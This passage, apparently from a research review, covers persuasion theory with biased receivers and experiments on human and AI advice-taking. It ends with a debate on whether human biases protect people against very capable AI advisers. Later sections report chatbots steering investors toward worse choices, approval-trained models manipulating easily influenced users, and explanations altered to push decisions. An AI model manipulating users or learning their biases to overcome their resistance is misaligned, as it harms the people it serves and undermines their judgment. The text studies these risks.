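Pan and colleagues' method, which they call safe exploration, starts from the strongest evidence he could need and weakens it in steps. When the judge first acquits after an incriminating report, he goes back to the last strength that worked and continues with much smaller steps. Each new step size is the square of the previous one. In their example, the lowest λ at which persuasion is possible is 0.467, and the search goes like this:

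| Step in λ | Values of λ he tries | First failure | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.967 | 1st try | 0.467 to 0.967 |
| 1/4 | 0.717 | 1st try | 0.467 to 0.717 |
| 1/16 | 0.529, 0.592, 0.654, 0.717 | 4th try | 0.654 to 0.717 |
| 1/256 | 0.658 upwards | 12th try | 0.697 to 0.701 |
| 1/65,536 | 0.69715 upwards | 188th try | 0.69999 to 0.70000 |

In the last row he makes 188 tries, but 187 of them succeed with evidence only slightly stronger than necessary, and he loses about a quarter of a conviction across those 187. Each row contains just one failure.

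### How small the losses are

If the prosecutor has 65,536 cases, the search in the table is all he needs. His expected loss over all of them is about 6 convictions, out of the nearly 22,000 that an informed prosecutor would win. Halving the range would typically cost him about 16. (These totals come from working through the two algorithms.)

The gap between halving and safe exploration widens as the number of cases, T, grows. The regret from halving grows like log T, because the prosecutor needs a more precise estimate when he will use it more often, and each doubling of precision takes another test. The regret from safe exploration grows like log log T. In base 2, log T is 16 and log log T is 4 for 65,536 cases, and they are 32 and 5 for 4.3 billion cases. With safe exploration, going from thousands of cases to billions therefore adds one row to the table, and the prosecutor loses one or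 two more convictions.

Pan and colleagues prove that no method can make the sender's losses grow more slowly than log log T. They divide any search into stages. In each stage, the sender either tries weaker evidence and risks a failure, or sticks with stronger evidence and wastes some of it. Either way, his expected loss per stage is at least a fixed amount.

These results describe growth rates, and the constants depend on the case. The constant in Pan and colleagues' upper bound is about 6 in their example. It rises to 25 with a prior of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.5, and to almost 10,000 with a prior of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.02. When the threshold is that close to the prior, even a judge with λ near 0.01 can be persuaded, and at such low values a tiny difference in λ greatly changes the evidence she needs. Rare claims also slow the sender down, because incriminating reports are rare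 too.

Most of the loss also comes early. The first three rows of the table cover about 18 cases, in which the prosecutor wins three convictions, while one who already knew the receiver's bias would expect six. Revealing the truth every time would have won him between four and five. A sender who will meet a receiver only a few times may therefore do better by giving her strong evidence than by trying to learn her bias.

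Pan and colleagues get the same log log T rate for any finite number of possible facts and actions. Here the sender can't start with safe exploration, because while λ is very uncertain, there may be no report that is sure to produce the action he wants. He first uses Chen and colleagues' test to narrow the range of λ quickly, regardless of how much payoff he loses, and then switches to safe exploration.

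The prosecutor may not know how common guilt is, but in the courtroom this hardly matters. He can start by incriminating no innocent defendants, then adjust the share he incriminates until the judge stops convicting. In Pan and colleagues' example, this happens just above one in nine. He never learns whether she is conservative or guilt is rarer than he thought, but he doesn't need to know. His regret still grows like log log T. With more possible facts and actions, the two unknowns are harder to separate. Regret must then grow at least as fast as log T in some cases, and nobody has yet found a method that achieves this rate in general.

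### What the sender has to take for granted

All of these results assume that λ stays the same. If the prosecutor has settled on reports worth 0.75 and λ then drops from 0.70 to 0.69, the receiver needs 0.757 and he stops winning convictions. Reports worth 0.79 would still work if λ fell to 0.65, and they would lower his conviction rate only from 33% to 32%. A bias that changes a lot from week to week would be much harder to protect against.

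A bias might also change because the receiver learns from experience. In *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023), Chen and Lin study a receiver who uses past results to decide how to respond to each message. Learning this way doesn't necessarily protect her, since the sender can do almost as well as with a standard Bayesian receiver, and sometimes much better. In the later *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024), such a receiver doesn't need to know the prior or how the sender chooses his messages.

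The sender also needs to know the form of the bias, but only if he wants to apply what he has learned to a case with a different prior or different stakes. If both stay the same, he only needs to know the weakest report that persuades the judge. Suppose he finds that this report is worth 0.75 in the running example. The judge could be a linear judge with λ = 0.5, a judge who follows Grether's rule with β = 0.5, or a Bayesian judge who wants 75% certainty. If the prior falls to 0.1, the first two need reports worth 0.9, while the third still needs 0.75. If the prior stays at 0.25 and the first two judges' threshold rises to 0.6, the linear judge needs 0.95 and the Grether judge needs 0.87.

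Pan and colleagues show that the sender learns almost as quickly when the prior and the stakes vary from case to case, but they assume that he sees these changes and that the linear formula holds throughout. They leave other updating rules for future work. Chen and colleagues' test works for a wider class of rules, as long as a more biased receiver is always more inclined to stay with her default action. They conjecture that testing becomes impossible if the receiver's prior and preferences are private, since different types of receivers might then respond to the same evidence in opposite ways.

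The analysis also assumes that the sender sees every action and that each action reflects the receiver's belief. Safe exploration never rechecks a result, so one mistake by the judge can mislead the prosecutor permanently. If she convicts by accident on a report that is too weak, he will treat that strength as safe, and all his later reports will fail. In practice he would repeat his tests, which takes longer. Pan and colleagues don't analyse noisy or missing feedback.

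Outside information makes learning much slower. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) considers an online marketplace whose Bayesian customers also read an independent review site. The marketplace knows each product's quality and sees whether a customer buys, but not what the reviews said, and it has to learn how informative the reviews are. The paper's algorithm guarantees regret that grows roughly like T^(3/4), which is 4,096 for 65,536 cases, compared with 4 for log log T. The average loss per customer still shrinks towards zero, but slowly, and a better algorithm might exist. The paper also cites a 2026 result by Bollini and colleagues on a related class of games, in which a player who sees only the other side's actions generally cannot learn to play well.

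### A receiver who pretends to be stubborn

Pan and colleagues' receiver always takes the action that looks best to her at the time. A judge who knew that the prosecutor was studying her might act differently. Suppose she is Bayesian, with the usual threshold of 0.5, but acquits unless a report raises her probability of guilt to at least 0.75. The prosecutor will wrongly conclude from his safe exploration that λ = 0.5, and he will supply reports that raise the probability to 0.75 from then on.

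The receiver's bluff makes her less accurate only when the sender tests her with a weaker report. If he sends one worth 0.70, she has a 70% chance of being wrong if she acquits and a 30% chance if she convicts. But his method runs only about five such tests in 65,536 cases, so she can expect about two extra wrong verdicts. In the remaining cases, bluffing raises her accuracy from 75% to 92%.

A method that learns easily from an honest receiver is therefore also easy to fool. A prosecutor who suspected a bluff could hold out with weaker reports, and the result might then depend on whether he or the judge would lose less by waiting. To bluff, the judge also has to recognise what he is doing and keep acquitting people who are probably guilty. Her protection then comes from a deliberate policy rather than an accidental bias.

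### One message for many people

A newspaper advertisement or a public warning reaches people with many values of λ. De Clippel and Zhang point out that being unsure about one receiver's updating rule is much like sending a public message to many receivers, so the same averaging method works for both.

Suppose judges' values of λ are spread evenly between one third and 1, and the prosecutor must use the same investigation for all of them. His best reports are worth about 0.85. They persuade 88% of judges and give him a conviction rate of 25.7%, hardly more than the 25% he would get by revealing the truth. If he could learn each judge's λ and design a separate investigation for her, the conviction rate would rise to 39% and the judges' average accuracy would fall from 93% to 86%.

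With a public message, the more conservative judges protect the more responsive ones, as in the earlier mix of Bayesian and conservative judges. Personal messages remove this protection. The most responsive judges lose the most, because the prosecutor can give each of them the weakest evidence she will accept. The few judges whom the public message did not persuade gain, because he now gives them evidence strong enough to act on.

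### Guarding against the worst case

A sender who can't learn the bias can choose evidence that works across a range of possible biases, an approach called robust persuasion. De Clippel and Zhang describe a prosecutor who thinks the judge is roughly Bayesian but fears that her belief may be off by up to some amount ε. If she convicts at a posterior of t, he aims for t + ε. With t = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, he aims for 0.55, and the share of defendants convicted falls only from 50% to about 45%.

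The less he knows about λ, the fewer convictions he can guarantee. If he knows only that λ is at least 0.5, he can guarantee a conviction rate of one third by using reports worth 0.75. If he knows only that it is at least one third, the only safe reports are conclusive, so he has to reveal the truth. If λ might be even lower, he can't guarantee any convictions with a single report.

A small uncertainty about a receiver's preferences can occasionally make a large difference to the sender's payoff. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, describe a job candidate who influences what a recruiter learns by suggesting referees. She is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified. Her payoff is 1 from a long-term contract, 0.1 from a short-term one, and 0 from a rejection. Even when the recruiter is certain that she is qualified, he is almost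 indifferent between the two contracts. If he very slightly prefers the long-term one, she can get an average payoff of 0.5 by revealing the truth. If he very slightly prefers the short-term one, he will never offer the long-term one, and she gets less than 0.1 whatever she does. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that in almost all persuasion problems, however, a tiny uncertainty about the receiver's preferences barely reduces the sender's payoff.

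The candidate can be cautious in more than one way. If she wants the best guaranteed payoff, she should assume the long-term contract is out of reach and aim for the short-term one. But if that assumption is wrong, she gives up at least 0.4. If she instead reveals the truth, her payoff is never more than 0.1 below what she could have got had she known the recruiter's preferences.

In *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022), the sender first narrows his options to the plans with the best worst-case payoff, then picks the one that does best if things go as he expects. He is uncertain about what else the receiver might learn, but he knows how she updates her beliefs.

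In one courtroom example, half of defendants are innocent, a quarter have committed a misdemeanour and a quarter a felony. The judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least two thirds, and gives the maximum sentence if the probability that a guilty defendant committed a felony is at least one half. The prosecutor wants long sentences. The standard solution is to clear half of the innocent defendants and call everyone else guilty. The judge then gives three quarters of all defendants the maximum sentence.

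That plan leaves the judge exactly at her threshold, which a hostile witness can exploit by occasionally revealing that a defendant committed a felony. When he reveals nothing, the probability of guilt falls just below two thirds and the judge acquits. By revealing felonies very rarely, he can bring the prosecutor's payoff as close to zero as he likes. The robust plan clears every innocent defendant and hides only which crime the guilty ones committed. Half of defendants then get the maximum sentence if no witness appears. Even with a hostile witness, the prosecutor still gets as much as he would have by revealing everything.

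The innocent defendants do much better under the robust plan, but Dworczak and Pavan caution that robustness does not always mean revealing more. They prove only that for any standard solution there is a robust one that is either more informative or informative in a different way, so the two cannot be ranked. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) gives a formal foundation for similar behaviour by a sender who fears that fact-checkers or other sources will tell the receiver more than he does.

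A sender's ignorance doesn't always help the receiver, as in Pan and colleagues' three-action example. In *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (2022), the sender doesn't know the receiver's prior and plans for whichever prior would be worst for the sender. He hedges by recommending approval in more situations than he otherwise would, but less often in each. When he knows even less about the prior, both he and the receiver can end up worse off.

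## Experiments on whether people and AI systems adapt to a listener's bias

The formal results assume that the sender knows the receiver's bias or can learn it, and that he then works out his best response. Experiments can show whether people and AI systems do anything like this.

An AI adviser might change a person's decisions simply because it argues well. It might instead model her individually, so that its messages work better on her than on somebody else, or overcome a particular bias that would otherwise have protected her, as the informed prosecutor does. Showing that AI persuades people doesn't establish either of these stronger claims, since an adviser whose arguments work on everyone can persuade without any information about anyone's λ.

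### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists usually measure responsiveness to advice by asking someone for a numerical estimate, showing her an adviser's estimate, and letting her revise her own. The weight of advice is the share of the gap that she closes:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If someone guesses that two cities are 100 miles apart, hears 200 from an adviser and settles on 140, they have given the advice a weight of 0.4.

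That is close to normal. Across 129 samples with 17,296 participants, the average weight is 0.39. It was 0.48 when participants had reason to think the advice was good, 0.37 when they had no information about its quality, and 0.32 when they had reason to think it was poor, though the difference between the last two is not statistically significant. Age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference. The true average may be lower than 0.39, because there are signs that studies finding little advice-taking went unpublished, and because the usual calculation treats people who move away from the advice as if they had ignored it.

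The formula looks like the conservative judge's, with the advice in place of the correct posterior, but 0.39 is not an estimate of λ. A weight of 1 would mean ignoring one's own estimate, which is seldom sensible. If the adviser and the receiver are equally well informed and make independent errors, the receiver should give the advice a weight of 0.5. By that standard, the average participant moved about 78% as far as she should have. If a judge had λ = 0.78, an informed prosecutor could get at most 44% of defendants convicted instead of 50%, and the judge would be right 81% of the time instead of 75%.

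If the adviser knows more than the receiver, the ideal weight is higher and the same behaviour implies a lower λ. For example, if the ideal weight for a good adviser is 0.75, the 0.48 that people gave such advisers corresponds to λ = 0.64, and the prosecutor would win convictions in 39% of cases. These conversions are rough, but they suggest that ordinary discounting leaves an informed sender with most of his influence.

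People's reliance on advice also varies a lot from one occasion to the next, which the average doesn't show. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) collected nearly 8,000 responses to advice on four tasks, and people changed their answers only about half the time. An average weight could therefore come from people who follow advice closely on some occasions and ignore it on others.

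How much protection the receiver gets depends on how she underreacts to evidence. A judge with λ = 0.5 updates half as far as a Bayesian would on every report, which forces the prosecutor to supply better evidence and makes her right 92% of the time. Another judge ignores half of all reports at random and treats the rest as a Bayesian would, so she updates just as far on average. But stronger evidence has no effect on the reports she ignores, so the prosecutor's best plan is the one he would use on a Bayesian. He convicts 25% of defendants, half as many as he would with a Bayesian judge, and she is right 75% of the time, the same as a Bayesian.

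### Whether people discount AI advice more

There is only poor evidence that the algorithm aversion Pan and colleagues describe is a general habit. Such a habit might offer some protection against AI advisers in particular. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Researchers they asked to predict the result expected the opposite.

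Whether people follow AI or human advice more seems to depend a good deal on the task. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) compared the two on four tasks. Participants changed their answers more often after AI advice when dating paintings, recognising cities or guessing incomes from census data, and more often after human advice when detecting sarcasm. The difference was about six percentage points on each task.

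A meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants shows a similar split. According to MIT Sloan, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer humans, by about half a standard deviation. The preference for AI was stronger in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour.

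A separate meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people generally prefer human advice when they have to act on it, but show no preference when they are only judging its quality. The preference for humans weakens when the decision feels remote from the person's own life. By contrast, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes accumulating evidence that people use advice to the same extent whether it comes from an AI or a human.

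One of the newest experiments shows how much liking an adviser can differ from following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some got no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

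Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by around 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Yet they gave £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences are small enough to be chance. (The study could not rule out a difference of a few pounds.)

The AI had no instruction to push for any particular split, and it mostly went along with what people already wanted. It endorsed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it suggested giving £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The more an adviser agreed with participants, the less manipulative they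 thought it was, whether it was human or AI. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a patient sender could make a receiver less wary by agreeing with them first.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, directly measured how much weight people gave to advice. As part of a university assignment, 69 participants played city managers in an online game and made forecasts, such as the number of applications for a municipal grant. They then saw a recommendation from an "enterprise AI", a "personal AI" or a human expert. The average weights were 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, respectively. All three advisers were fictional, and the experimenters had written their recommendations in advance. Every participant also saw the sources in the same order and on different tasks, so the small differences may not be due to the source.

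The ranking even changes with the method of calculation. Fitting a single weight to all the rounds for a source, instead of averaging over participants, gives 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for each of the other two. This method counts rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the participant's own forecast, so people may have moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when the gap was wide. If so, an adviser could overcome discounting by exaggerating, as the analyst did with the investor who moved halfway to any forecast. But the participants with the widest gaps may just have been those who knew they were guessing, and people might respond differently to a deliberately inflated figure.

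Distrust of AI is therefore an unreliable defence, because people distrust it only on some tasks. They would also find it hardest to notice bad advice on the kinds of question where they think machines are more capable.

### Human senders adapt a little

People adapt to a listener's bias when they are paid to be believed. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2021) studied senders facing receivers prone to motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence partly by whether one would like it to be true. American social media users exchanged messages on questions such as whether immigrants commit more crime than citizens and whether gun reform reduced homicides. The sender learned the right answer and the receiver's current belief, then sent either the true answer or the false one. The receiver rated how likely the message was to be true. Some senders earned more for a higher rating,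 while the others' earnings did not depend on it.

Paying senders to seem truthful made them lie more often, by 7.3 percentage points. Among receivers with the same current belief, paid senders were also 7.1 points more likely to send the false answer when it suited the receiver's party than when the truth did. The standard error is 3.2 points, so the real effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 points. Senders without this incentive showed no such pattern.

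This could have happened for reasons unrelated to motivated reasoning. A sender might have thought that receivers expect strangers to lie against their party, and so trust a message that favours it. Thaler ran a second experiment to rule this out. A receiver first named a number that she thought was as likely to be above the right answer as below it. A computer then told her which side the answer fell on, and she judged whether it was telling the truth. Since she thought both sides equally likely, the message's content gave her no reason to trust or distrust the computer. If she was more inclined to believe the message that favoured her party, she was engaging in politically motivated reasoning.

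The senders in this experiment had no contact with the receivers and only chose which of the computer's two messages would count for their pay. Those paid according to the receiver's rating were 14.5 percentage points more likely to choose the false message when it suited the receiver's party than when the true message did (standard error 4.5). Most senders were also willing to pay to learn the receiver's party when the question was political, though not when it was neutral, and they used this information to choose more false messages.

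So ordinary people recognised a bias, paid to learn its direction, and adjusted to it, although they overestimated how much party affected receivers' ratings. The receivers in the first experiment didn't allow for this adjustment, and their ratings were about the same whether or not the sender had a reason to tell them what they wanted to hear.

In Thaler's study, partisans' distrust of unwelcome claims gave senders a reason to stop telling them the truth, though that distrust might look like a defence against being talked out of their views. The model assumes a sender who wants both to be honest and to be believed. He can always do both with an unbiased receiver by telling the truth, but some truths make a biased receiver trust him less, so he starts to trade honesty against being believed.

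Some senders hold back from lying because of a bias of their own. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) found that people overestimate how much more believable the truth is than a lie. In a survey of 1,011 Americans, respondents thought the same statement was 19 to 26 percentage points more likely to be believed if it was true. The researchers then had 100 students each record two short videos, one describing a real news story and one an invented story, and paid them for each viewer they convinced. Another 193 people watched samples of the videos and guessed which were true.

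| | Senders expected viewers to believe | Viewers actually believed |
|---|---|---|
| True videos | 67% | 56% |
| False videos | 51% | 52% |

In a third experiment, 276 students chose whether to lie or tell the truth in a video. When a convincing lie paid twice as much as a convincing truth, 33% chose to lie. When a lie paid twice as much as the truth whether or not anyone believed it, 81% chose to lie. The need to persuade therefore deterred many students from lying.

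The students' beliefs alone can't explain their honesty. When a convincing lie paid double, the viewers' actual responses would have earned a liar an average of 1.04 units and an honest sender 0.56. If the students had the same expectations as those in the earlier experiment, they would have predicted 1.02 and 0.67, so they would still have expected lying to pay more. Presumably they were also held back by some dislike of lying. A sender who knew the true success rates and didn't mind lying would have had no reason to be honest, and the viewers, who were barely better than chance at spotting lies, would not have stopped him.

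These senders resemble those in the lie-detection experiments, who failed to lie more when a detector caught more of their lies. In both cases the senders' limitations partly protected the receivers, and there is no reason to expect a more capable sender to have the same limitations.

### Machines trained on a model of the receiver

A machine can use a receiver's habits more systematically than Thaler's senders did. In 2020, researchers fitted a neural network to data on people's choices and used it as a stand-in for a human player. They then trained an adversary to steer the stand-in towards choices they had picked. The adversary also succeeded in steering real people in three simple tasks (choosing between options, holding back a response, and a social decision game).

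The adversary never argued with anyone, but the experiment showed that a machine could learn regularities in human behaviour from data and exploit them without a theory of the biases. Learning this way would let a sender avoid one difficulty from the previous section, where the prosecutor needed to know the form of the judge's updating rule before he could apply what he had learned to new cases.

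Vodrahalli and colleagues used a similar method to change how people respond to advice. Their participants answered 32 questions with two possible answers each on one of the four tasks, marking both their answer and their confidence on a sliding scale. They then saw advice on the same scale and could revise their response. Participants knew the advice was right about 80% of the time. They gained from it, but less than they could have, because they discounted it even though it was honest. On the painting task, for example, their accuracy rose from 64% to 76%, which is still below that of the advice.

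The researchers fitted one neural network to predict whether a person would respond to a piece of advice, and another to predict how much their answer would change if they did. People were more likely to respond when the advice looked confident. The researchers used these predictions to search for the way of displaying confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate, and found that overstating it worked best.

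The formula for adjusting the displayed confidence has one setting that stretches it and another that adds a fixed amount. Adding one unit to the logarithm of the odds would turn a confidence of 60% into a displayed 80%, and no advice would be shown with less than 73% confidence. The recommended answer never changed. In tests on hundreds of people, the overconfident advice improved performance on all four tasks.

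This is very close to the informed sender's response to a conservative receiver. The adviser learns how much people discount what it tells them and exaggerates to compensate. But the adviser wanted exactly what the receiver wanted, so her discounting wasn't protecting her from anything, and restoring the adviser's influence made her better off. The experiment also used one rule for everybody instead of adapting to individuals. The "AI" was an average of earlier participants' answers, which made the advice sensible but is little evidence of what a more capable system could do. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use.

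Other researchers have used the same approach with hostile aims as well as helpful ones. They learned from data how people combine an AI's recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to push people towards chosen decisions. The altered explanations worked for both aims, and people often noticed nothing odd about them.

Compensating for a receiver's response is harder when she has other information. In the last part of Liu and Sinchaisri's game, the enterprise AI followed a policy of offsetting errors in the personal AI's advice. If the right answer was 500 and the personal AI recommended 450, the enterprise AI recommended 550, so that averaging the two gave the right answer. Participants' average error was 24.9 with this policy and 30.3 with ordinary advice, but the difference of about 5.5 has a 95% interval from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5, so the policy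 may have had no effect.

It fell short because people don't simply average the two recommendations. When both were shown in an earlier part of the game, participants gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to the enterprise AI and 0.28 to the personal AI. Someone who started at 400 would end at about 470 in this example. To bring her to 500, the enterprise AI would have to recommend 632. If she then didn't consult the personal AI, and its weight was split proportionally between her first forecast and the enterprise AI, she would end at 519.

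An adviser who doesn't know whether someone will get a second opinion can't choose one recommendation that works in both cases, even if he knows everything else about how that person weighs advice. Liu and Sinchaisri prove that the adviser's resulting loss disappears if the person always or never consults the other source, and is largest at some probability in between.

A sender who controls the interface could also easily make a second opinion less likely. In another part of the game, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained the advice in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character one, partly because many stopped trying and partly because many tried and failed. Of the 69 participants, 20 never obtained it. The codes got longer as the game went on, so fatigue may have contributed.

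### Chatbots with something to sell

The AI in Maier and colleagues' experiment had no goal, and the results are very different when it has one. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave 2,300 participants a financial choice with a right answer. 2,000 of them also had an adviser that was trying to sell them one of the options.

Each investor first decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two providers. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the fund's final value, while provider B charged 6 units and took 3%. Someone investing 45 units at a time has the equivalent of 39.1 left after fees with A and 37.8 with B, so A is better. At 100 units a time, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2, so B is better. Both funds tracked the same index, so the better provider stayed better whatever the market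 did.

The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, knew the fees and how much the investor had chosen to put in. The researchers told it which randomly chosen provider to promote, but not how to argue for it. Investors sent it between one and ten messages. In one version it appeared as a neutral assistant. In another it belonged to the investor's bank, and she knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on which provider she chose, but not which choice would earn it. In a third version the adviser was another participant who would earn a commission for selling the assigned provider, and the investor knew about the commission.

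Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better provider. With advice, the results were:

| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Paid human | 80% | 49% |

The chatbots shifted choices substantially in either direction, and more than the paid humans did. Greubel and colleagues also tested 200 people who reported working as financial advisers. They were more persuasive than the other humans but less persuasive than the AI. This is solid evidence that AI can persuade people to make a choice that is bad for them, at least when the difference is hard to see and the stakes are small. Picking the wrong provider cost these two example investors only 2% or 3% of their fund, and participants earned less than £5 on average.

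The bank's chatbot is the more interesting case because its investors had a clear reason to be suspicious. Greubel and colleagues expected the disclosure to weaken the chatbot's influence, but it had no measurable effect. They cite a similar 2026 result from Francesco Salvi and co-authors, in which chatbots led more people to choose sponsored products and clearly labelling the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

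The experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot argued away people's skepticism or the skepticism never arose. The chatbot had no description of how suspicious each investor was and no instruction to adapt to her. The simplest reading is that the warning didn't make people discount the advice much in the first place, so the chatbot had little skepticism to neutralize.

These investors would have lost little by being suspicious. Because the researchers chose the promoted provider at random, the recommendation alone gave no information about which provider was better. Averaged over good and bad recommendations, the bank's customers were right about 63% of the time, roughly the same as people with no adviser. A customer who ignored the recommendation and used the chatbot only to check the arithmetic could have done better than either group.

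It isn't clear why the AI did better than the humans. Both exchanged similar numbers of messages with investors, relied on similar arguments about fees, and gave clear recommendations equally often, although the AI wrote longer replies. The researchers had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, and its ratings accounted for a considerable part of the gap. But GPT-5 mini had written the AI's side of those conversations, so it may have favoured its own style.

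### What knowing the individual adds

The chatbot in the investment experiment was very persuasive even though it had almost no information about the person it was talking to. Larger experiments on political opinions also suggest that AI can persuade people without knowing much about them. In a 2025 paper, Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Giving it personal information about the participant added much less. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

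Personal information mattered more in a smaller 2025 experiment by Salvi and co-authors, in which 900 people took part in short online debates. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Without them, it had no clear advantage. The effect of personalization may therefore depend on the setting, or on what else the model already does well.

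Neither experiment tested the kind of knowledge the informed prosecutor uses. Age and politics may help a model predict which arguments someone will like, but λ describes how far a listener's beliefs move when she sees evidence, and two people with identical profiles could have very different values of λ. However, even without a profile, a model in conversation can drop points that leave someone unmoved and try others, so comparing models with and without personal information might understate how much they adapt.

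Training language models on users' approval can also lead them, without being instructed to, to manipulate users who are easy to influence while behaving normally with everyone else. This was found in simulations with simulated users, so the result shows that such training can produce this behavior, but not how often it does. The model picks out people with little protection, which is easier than getting past someone's protection.

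There is much less evidence that an AI system can overcome a specific protective bias than that it can persuade. Vodrahalli and colleagues come closest to showing this. They measured how people discounted advice and designed the advice to offset that discounting, but in their setting the receiver benefited when the adviser succeeded. The work on manipulated explanations had an adversarial aim, but it targeted people's general response to explanations rather than a bias that had been protecting them.

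A direct test of the claim would first show that a receiver's bias lowers a self-interested adviser's success or improves the receiver's decisions. It would next let the adviser learn about the bias, and then measure how much of its success the adviser recovered and how much of the receiver's benefit remained. None of these experiments took both steps. Greubel and colleagues' design has many of the necessary parts, including an adviser with its own goal, a choice with a right answer and a group that got no advice. But it doesn't measure how strongly each investor discounts the advice, or compare a chatbot that has this information with one that doesn't.

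## The case for and against relying on human biases against superhuman AI advisers

No experiment has yet tested whether human biases protect against an adviser far more capable than any person. Writers on AI risk therefore argue from other evidence, and they disagree about how well people would resist such an adviser.

### Reasons to expect resistance

*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay written when GPT-3 was still a leading language model, takes the danger seriously but gives an evolutionary reason for optimism. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost by being manipulated, so natural selection should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change someone's important decisions in a short conversation. The essay notes that political canvassing in the United States seems to have small effects, and that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican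 and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

Selection may have partly shaped human resistance to persuasion, but it did so against other humans, who rarely had much time to spend on any one target. An AI companion, tutor or assistant could spend months with each user. The essay suggests that an assistant that is reliably right on matters a user can check may also win the user's trust on matters they can't check.

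In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, because skilled humans are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. They add that many persuasion tests ask people only to change an opinion or give up a small sum, so the results are weak evidence about whether AI could talk anyone into something dangerous.

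Newer evidence counts against part of this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with lay people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Across 18,978 conversations, AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

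So the best human persuaders have not reached the limit of persuasion, at least in text. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, people often give to charity willingly, so the donations don't show whether people can be persuaded to act against their self-interest. The investment experiment in the previous section comes closer, because its chatbots sold people the worse of two funds and outdid professional advisers, but the buyers lost very little. Nobody has tested the prediction where people have a lot to lose.

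The AI's advantage seems to have come from producing more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. These results are therefore weak evidence on whether AI can counteract a particular bias.

### The argument against relying on biases

The case against treating such biases as a safeguard has four premises:

1. A bias protects the receiver only from a sender who doesn't adapt to it.
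2. A capable adviser can learn the bias.
3. Once the adviser adapts, it regains its influence.
4. It doesn't have to pay for that influence with more true information, because it can repeat, stage or select its messages.

If all four premises hold, nobody should count an accidental bias as a safeguard against a very capable adviser, but each premise is open to dispute.

### Adapting can help the receiver

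The first premise is false when applied to the judge's accuracy. At λ = 0.5, her bias makes her verdicts more accurate only if the prosecutor knows about it and responds with a single stronger report. If AI advisers could adapt only in this way, we might want them to learn how stubborn people are, because they would then have to supply better evidence.

But accuracy counts wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally. The judge convicts no innocent people when the prosecutor is unaware of her bias, but about 8 innocent people per 100 defendants when he knows about it. She accepts this because the informed prosecutor also enables her to convict all 25 guilty defendants. Someone who thought a wrongful conviction more than three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would prefer that the prosecutor had never learned about the judge's bias.

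People who worry about powerful AI often have lopsided decisions of this kind in mind. Suppose an official must decide whether to waive a safety check, and wrongly waiving it would do far more harm than wrongly keeping it. If she weighs the two errors more evenly than the public would, an adviser that regains its influence by adapting to her bias can leave the public worse off, even though her decisions improve by her own standards. The bias was useful for such decisions because it blocked that influence.

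### People differ and change

The sender learned λ easily from a judge whose λ never changed, but people are less uniform. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 participants who each talked with one of four leading language models about polarizing topics such as climate change. The models persuaded some kinds of people and not others, and the paper links their success to trust in AI and to emotional appeals.

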